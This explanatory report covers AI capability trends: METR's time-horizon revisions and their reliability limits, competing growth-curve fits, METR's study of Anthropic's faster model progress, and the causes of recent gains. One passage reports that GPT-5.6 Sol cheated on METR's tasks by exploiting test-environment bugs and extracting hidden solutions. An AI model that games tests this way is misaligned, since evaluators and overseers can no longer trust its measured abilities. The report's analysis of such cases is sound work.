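For the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, all from 2023 or later. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early values and higher late ones made the trend line steeper. The doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell from 188 days to 148, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because the oldest models kept their old values.

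In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. This moved the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models and shorter tasks for weak ones, slightly exaggerating the trend. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

METR also tested how much other reasonable choices would matter. The effects were largest for Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

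| Change to the method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope β for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, a better record on short tasks counterintuitively gives a shorter horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

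The result that excludes public tasks depends on very few tasks. On four machine-learning research tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of work.

At the recent pace, the length of tasks that agents complete would grow from the lowest figure in the table to the published one in only about two months. The choice of tasks creates much more uncertainty. Lee reports METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and growth from the bottom of that range to the top would take eleven months at the same pace.

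### Long tasks that nobody has timed

The revised set has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14. METR measured how long people take on only 5 of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. It finds that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are likely to be too high, because a large error can place a shorter task among them.

In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend because task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range. But he passes on a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

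The arithmetic supports both of them. Suppose the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was half the published figure, an error of one doubling. That is around 8% of the roughly 13 doublings in the whole 10,000-fold range, but about 40% of the 2.4 doublings in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the revised set nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Mythos's result was at least 16 hours and that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

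Extra attempts at the same five tasks add little information. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, a model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time. If a horizon depended on the five tasks alone, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6, that error corresponds to a factor of five in task length in either direction.

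GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. The model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats those attempts. METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian still described Mythos as the last point on the chart. METR has meanwhile proposed another measure, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300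 for six models. The measure doesn't require ever longer tasks with known human completion times, but it can't extend the old trend because it is in dollars and has no long record.

The horizon series is therefore evidence of a faster pace from some time in 2024 to early 2026. It can't show whether the pace changed again after that.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Even before the chart reached its limit, the data couldn't determine the shape of the growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed METR's revised results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, using a Bayesian form of item response theory in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

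Moss then fitted four curves for how ability changes over time. They had nearly identical predictive accuracy but produced different forecasts. Forecasts by the AI Futures Project use the 125-year horizon as a threshold for automated programming.

| Curve for ability | Effect on the horizon | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant doubling time | September 2028 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
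| Quadratic | Doubling time keeps shrinking | November 2027 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | Can speed up or slow down; here it sped up | January 2028 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates ten months apart for one-month tasks and more than two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks. For 125-year tasks, the average date is July 2032 under the linear curve and December 2029 under the quadratic curve. Task length has to double about 10.6 times to go from one month to 125 years. Each doubling takes 4.3 months under the linear curve. Under the quadratic curve, doublings take 2.4 months on average and keep getting shorter.

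Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a specific date. The data contain almost no information about that date, because they barely changed his starting assumptions about it.

This result is compatible with a break in 2024. The revised data start in 2023, so most of the data Moss used come from after the proposed dates for the break. When he added the older models, a kink appeared around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, that a single smooth curve fit poorly. He didn't fit a bent line. His main finding is that a constant fast pace, a rising pace and the start of a slowdown all fit the later data. Moss warns that his intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact.

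Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because they ignored how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. METR staff replied that their curves already include much of this variation, since they fit the results of all tasks of each length together. Moss withdrew his description of METR's method but kept his lower estimates. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute affects the estimated length of the horizon far more than its growth. Using Moss's lower figures delays his forecasts by less than two years.

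### The S-curve and the models that followed

Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a ceiling of about 200 minutes. The newest model in their data came out in November 2025, so results from later models can be used to test the curve. Opus 4.6 is well above the ceiling, and even the low end of its estimated range is 5 hours (300 minutes).

METR's change of tasks doesn't explain why Mythos's measured horizon is so far above the curve's ceiling. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and if the ceiling rose by as much, it would be just over 5 hours. Mythos's measured horizon of at least 16 hours is three times that. The measurement is too unreliable to give Mythos's exact horizon, but an error large enough to bring it down to the ceiling seems unlikely.

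Ge and colleagues also fitted a two-part model, which allows more growth. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last midpoint, though more slowly as each part levels off. In their fit, the last midpoint was that of the reasoning curve, in June 2026, and the forecast stayed close to METR's original trend until about then. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, that trend reaches less than 6 hours by July 2026. The reasoning curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the ceiling should be below about 12 hours if the base curve has nearly levelled off by then. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos exceeded that.

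The fitted version of the two-part model therefore also made predictions that were too low. A version with a later midpoint is still possible. METR has no reliable measurements after May 2026, so its data can't show whether growth has begun to slow.

On its web page, METR rejects an S-curve because its data show no sign of a slowdown, and data from so early in a curve can't show where it would level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that all exponential growth ends, as an epidemic's does when few people are left to infect, but mocks the habit of answering a forecast merely by pointing out that the curve could flatten first.

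Ge and colleagues' paper later became a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its stated goal is still only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and Moss's results support that more modest claim.

### Horizons outside the test

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so its trend may not apply to other work. When METR used the same method in other fields, it found similar exponential trends but time horizons of very different lengths. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

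Naam compares the horizons with company data on real research tasks. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of task length. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of more than threefold. But a constant gap of any size would not change the doubling time, so Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short record, though, and researchers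 may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

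## A study inside one company: Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

METR's time horizon chart stopped giving reliable readings in May 2026, and the public capability index leaves out models that only their developers can test. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

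Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and saw data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

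In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project share this view. METR finds a marked speed-up surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening on uncutnews.ch. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because the result went against METR's expectations, the team is less likely to have read a speed-up into ambiguous data.

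### Anthropic's index and the ratio of slopes

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. It first appeared in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

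*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the public index.

To detect a change of pace, Anthropic fits a bent line to the scores and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it. METR estimates this ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The LessWrong user dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways, and *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 would make the earlier slope about 15 points a year.

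The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it partly because the earlier slope is in the denominator. Lowering that slope from 15 points a year to 12 would raise the ratio by about 0.5, to 2.4, while raising it to 18 would lower the ratio by only 0.3, to 1.6. If someone chose October 2025 as the break because the scores turned upwards there, the true interval is wider, as it is for any break date found by searching.

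The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

Three models can change the slope because they come at the end of the record. When the second part of the line has a fixed starting point, a score twelve months after the break affects its slope twice as much as a score six months after. With an earlier slope of 15 points a year, ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 differ by only 3 points after a year. So the newest models need to score only a few points above the line for 1.7 to raise the ratio to 1.9.

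Adding unreleased models could also exaggerate the gain, because every model spends some time inside the company before its release. If a chart compares the best public models of 2024 with the best internal models of 2026, some of the apparent gain comes only from counting the later models before their release. At the old pace, a three-month head start adds nearly 4 points, more than the difference between the two ratios adds in a year. But this could explain only the rise from 1.7 to 1.9, since the Haiku card's figure doesn't depend on the new models.

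The estimate varies much more with other choices.

| Data or method | Ratio of later slope to earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

Every figure in the table is above 1, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. But a ratio of 1.1 would be too small to notice. The figures also aren't independent, because they are based on many of the same scores.

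### A jump at Mythos or a steeper line

In spring 2026 Anthropic's data still appeared to show a jump. The company fitted a line through eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to five months of progress at that rate. But the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so size could explain Mythos Preview's high score without any change in the pace of research.

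A jump of this kind can also produce a misleading ratio. Suppose progress continues at 15 points a year, but a one-off jump adds 6 points halfway through the year after the supposed break. If scores arrive evenly and the old line stays fixed, the best-fitting second piece has a slope of nearly 22 points a year. The ratio is then about 1.45, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump.

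The later models make a one-time jump less convincing as the whole explanation. dprkay's version fits the scores quite well with a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards that is 1.63 times the earlier one. This is an informal fit to a few models, with no uncertainty interval, but it offers a useful middle position in which part of the 1.9 may come from a one-time gain and the rest from a faster pace. METR's broad range allows for this.

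### The slow baseline and the choice of tasks

Anthropic's own figure is higher than the 1.4 for all developers' models, and METR offers two possible explanations. The AECI may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look too high in comparison. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' tuning may have inflated the general record and hidden some of the real speed-up.

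The first possibility could account for the whole difference. If the earlier slope was 21 points a year instead of 15, the later slope of 29 would be 1.4 times as steep, not 1.9 times. METR also lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If it was, some of the recent growth is a return to a normal pace.

Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR also cautions that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messy work whose goals are harder to define. Todd finds that AECI scores correlate closely with METR's time horizons, and suggests that both may be weighted toward programming tasks that models carry out as agents.

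Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the uncertainty is greatest for the models that have the most influence on the new slope.

The error could also go the other way, since METR says growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. For example, a model can become much more useful after only a small gain in its score if it becomes reliable enough to finish a job without help. METR doesn't estimate the size of this effect, so the effect makes the central figure more uncertain but doesn't change it.

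### Why METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the steeper slope. Anthropic uses more compute each year, but it did before October 2025 too, and that steady growth helps explain the old slope. Compute would have had to start growing faster to explain the steeper one, and METR saw the internal figures and found that it hadn't.

Other causes are harder to rule out. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a major research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent gain to progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort.

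METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. For this to be right, the other causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew, without leaving an obvious dip in the record. That is possible, but it would make the date when the line turned upwards a poor guide to when AI began to matter. METR based the 80% on its judgement of what else could explain the pace, and no experiment compared research with and without AI.

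The 80% figure applies to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. If the causes multiply instead of adding up, the answer is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. With METR's rounder figure of "around twice", the two answers are 1.8 and 1.74. So on METR's central figures, AI has not yet doubled the pace by itself, even though the overall pace has roughly doubled.

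Code output gives a separate estimate. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, accepts that eight times the code isn't eight times the research. But he argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, researchers became more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried.

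In one simple model, research output equals code^a × other work^(1 − a), where a is the weight of coding. If a is one-third and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output doubles. But if AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the amount of useful code has risen only fourfold, and output rises to 1.6 times its original level. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and nobody can settle the matter from these figures without a measure of code quality.

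### Staff surveys and the twelvefold estimate

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. People also find it hard to estimate how long a job would have taken without a tool they now use all day. In its page on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) says the most severe problem with such surveys is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

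Earlier surveys had similar problems. The LessWrong user wunan discusses a system card in which heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of two times and a mean above three, but doubts these figures because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The gap between the median and the mean also shows how a few very high answers can raise an average. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

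Even an accurate answer of twelve wouldn't mean that research goes twelve times as fast. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged,

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times faster (s = 0.55, k = 12), the whole job goes twice as fast, because the remaining 45% takes as long as before and now accounts for most of the time. So METR's estimate of a doubling and the staff's estimate of a twelvefold speed-up could both be right, but only if the staff were thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most. With the same s, raising k from 6 to 12 increases the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0.

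### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. An August 2025 survey gives an early point of comparison. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the 132 engineers surveyed could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude, mainly the tedious parts.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced a stricter measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic estimates this share at 26%, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings could affect both the estimated share and its apparent growth.

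This measure shows who does the work, not how fast the models improve. If the 26% is a share of working time, the formula above gives a research speed-up of only 1.35 times, even if Claude finished its share instantly, assuming the other 74% went no faster than before. To double the speed of research, AI would also have to help people with the work they still lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that most of the speed-up comes from assistance and only a little from work AI does alone.

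The rise since February is striking, but two readings are too few to show the shape of the curve. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through both readings would reach 50% in February 2027, while a logistic curve would reach it in October 2026. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts also assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does. Anthropic probably gave Claude the easiest parts first, so the later parts may take longer.

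### Whether the pace is still rising

The faster pace since October 2025 may be constant rather than still rising. If models now gain 29 points every year, the line is steeper than before but straight. In a self-reinforcing speed-up, each year's gain would be larger than the last. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased again recently, but its published ratio can't test this because it uses one slope for the whole period after the break.

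A year of data is too short to divide in two. Suppose Anthropic trains eight models a year and their scores scatter by 2 points around the line. The slope over each half-year then has a standard error of about 7 points a year, by the formula given earlier, and the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of about 10. A rise from 24 points a year in the first half to 34 in the second would be only one standard error, which noise could easily produce.

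Naam found that task lengths grew slowly inside OpenAI between June and October 2026, which suggests that real work was changing more slowly. If AI were speeding up research more every month, we would expect task lengths to grow at least as fast as before.

The comparison doesn't refute METR's finding. Naam's data come from a different company and measure task length, while METR compared a year of Anthropic's benchmark scores with the period before it. OpenAI also estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, so the choice of months matters. Naam's objection is stronger against claims that the acceleration is compounding than against a one-time doubling of the pace, which could already have happened before June.

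The public index's nearly constant pace up to June 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic's unreleased models could have been improving faster at the time. Outsiders can't check this until the company releases them.

### The redactions and the twofold threshold

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence under its right to redact non-public information. A table in the public version lists what was removed, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

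Zvi infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can examine the published ratios, but they largely have to trust METR on the 80% attributed to AI.

The result matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, contains a threshold for acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

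- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- Automation of research by AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, which is a stricter baseline than the average used in METR's ratio. If Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was unusually slow, METR's 1.9 overstates how close the company is to the threshold. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, so it can be met even if AI didn't double the pace by itself.

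Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup were already close to a factor of two in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

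In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which could be below or above a threshold of two.

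By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The remaining disagreement is numerically small, and the published evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2.0. The disagreement matters mainly because Anthropic has tied safety measures to the threshold, including better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

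Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would report in the following weeks on its analysis of the pace and where it stands relative to the threshold.

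## Models of what caused the faster pace and whether it can last

METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI doing part of the research. That can't explain the earlier speed-up in 2024, because AI was not yet much help to researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, the estimates didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. How long the faster pace can last depends partly on what caused the 2024 speed-up.

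### Testing the causes against the date

Higher spending on training is the easiest explanation to reject, because training compute did not start growing faster at the same time. The training figures leave out experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reconstructs OpenAI's total research compute, including experiments, from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. That total also grew at a nearly constant percentage rate from 2018 to 2025. The reconstruction relies on guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them, so it could miss a small change.

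Three other possible causes of the acceleration arrived together in September 2024 with o1-preview: much more reinforcement learning, training in chains of thought, and more computation per answer. Most estimates place the acceleration earlier. Growth in the capability index sped up in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up somewhere between March and October. An informal re-analysis of METR's data estimated the date thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time, and 95% of the estimates fell before mid-May.

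The early dates would rule out all three explanations if they were exact, but a bent line tends to place a sudden jump too early, as seen with the index. Developers may also have used reinforcement learning before it produced long chains of thought. Some observers suspect this was the case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming when it came out in June 2024. Early use of reinforcement learning would also help explain why models without reasoning improved quickly that year, which longer answers can't explain. The dates therefore fit reinforcement learning slightly better than the other two explanations, though developers haven't published how much of it they used.

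Comparing two models can separate causes that dates can't. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well the reasoning model would have done if its answers had been as short as the older model's. Any lead it would still have comes from better training, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

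| Test | Gain from training, in points | Gain from longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The two causes still depend on each other, because the model learned through reinforcement learning to use a long answer well. We also can't tell from one pair of models from one company whether later generations gained in the same way.

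### Becker's doubt about reinforcement learning

Joel Becker, a METR researcher, is sceptical that reinforcement learning explains the bend in METR's chart. Becker, in *Straight lines on graphs*, offers three explanations that he suspects matter more:

- The tasks that count most in the measurement increasingly resemble the tasks that developers train on. Both kinds need answers that a program can check cheaply.
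- The harder tasks may favour AI. On some of them, for example, a model can run the scoring program again and again as it works.
- The chart has only about 20 effective data points, so the bend could be luck.

Luck has become a less likely explanation because more models have followed the faster trend, as Becker expected if the bend was real. The first explanation is harder to dismiss. If it is right, models did improve faster on METR's tasks but would have improved more slowly on a more representative set. WeirdML results show no speed-up, which is consistent with this explanation, though they are weak evidence.

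If reinforcement learning did raise the pace, Becker suggests thinking of progress in two parts. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, improves nearly every skill. Reinforcement learning adds extra progress in the fields a developer chooses, because building practice tasks for every field would cost too much. A developer could later move that effort from programming to another field. Measured progress in programming would then slow, and in the other field it would speed up, without any change in the overall pace of research.

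### Why a small input can produce a surge

Reinforcement learning initially used so little of the training compute that Ord thought developers could multiply that amount by 10 or 100 before doubling the total. For instance, if it uses 1 unit out of 100, a hundredfold increase brings the total to only 199.

In the invented figures below, the total training budget grows fourfold a year. Spending on reinforcement learning starts at 1% of that budget and grows tenfold a year until it takes up the whole budget.

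| Year | Total budget | Reinforcement learning | Share of budget | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 10× |
| 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 6% | 10× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 1,000 | 16% | 10× |
| 4 | 25,600 | 10,000 | 39% | 10× |
| 5 | 102,400 | 100,000 | 98% | 10× |
| 6 | 409,600 | 409,600 | 100% | 4.1× |

From year 6, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget. If each tenfold increase adds 5 points to an index, the index gains 5 points a year during the surge and 3 points a year afterwards. Real surges end sooner because pre-training also needs part of the budget. Faster growth also shortens the surge. If reinforcement learning grew a hundredfold a year, it would use up this budget in less than a year and a half.

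The gains from a surge remain after it ends. Suppose time horizons double every three and a half months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. From then on, they would be about eleven times as long as they would have been without the surge, a lead equal to two years of progress at the slower pace.

The public index hasn't shown such a slowdown since the first reasoning models came out. Either reinforcement learning started from a very small share, or other improvements have taken over as its growth slowed.

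Some of those improvements may also be one-off gains. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pre-training text is one, because a developer can remove the bad text only once. They are more hopeful about practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which AI systems could help design. Some gains have a fixed limit, too. If a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

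### The cost of longer answers

Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that more of future progress will have to come from longer answers. He expects this to delay advanced AI. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for computation again with every answer. In Ord's comparison, the reasoning model's chains of thought were up to 30 times as long as the older model's answers, and so up to 30 times as expensive.

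His estimate of how poorly reinforcement learning scales relies on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, using longer answers with 100 times as much computation raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so it needs a 10,000-fold increase in computation (100 squared) to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation per answer.

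Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer answers brought much of the gain, but disputes how long the costs will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million units of output text to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI also gives little weight to the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better training methods can also make the slope much steeper.

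Ord asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of AI agents has been growing along with the length of their tasks. The falling prices don't fully answer this question, because they apply to capabilities that already exist. A record-setting model could still cost more to run each year even if last year's abilities became cheap.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost for tasks at each new model's 50% horizon has not risen. Horizons still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost.

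Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that total cost can mislead because it rises with the size of the task. If an agent spends $5 on a one-hour task and $40 on an eight-hour task, it spends more on the second only because that task is larger. Ord's worry that longer answers are driving progress applies only if the cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same task.

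This is good evidence that rising costs didn't produce METR's recent trend. It is compatible with Ord's comparison of the two Claude models, because an answer can become 30 times as expensive and still cost little compared with an engineer's time. So the cost of answers is unlikely to end the faster pace soon, at least for software tasks. The supply of compute for training and experiments may be a tighter limit.

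### Adding up compute and algorithms

Growth accounting, which economists use to divide a country's growth among its causes, can also be applied to AI. Whitfill and colleagues write it for METR's time horizon as

horizon growth = γ × (compute growth + algorithmic growth)

Each growth rate is the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. Algorithmic growth is the growth rate of training efficiency. The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when either quantity rises by 1%.

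The researchers estimated γ by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were built with nearly the same methods, so differences between them come mainly from compute. The estimate for γ was about 0.45. A single slope fitted both families quite well, though gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

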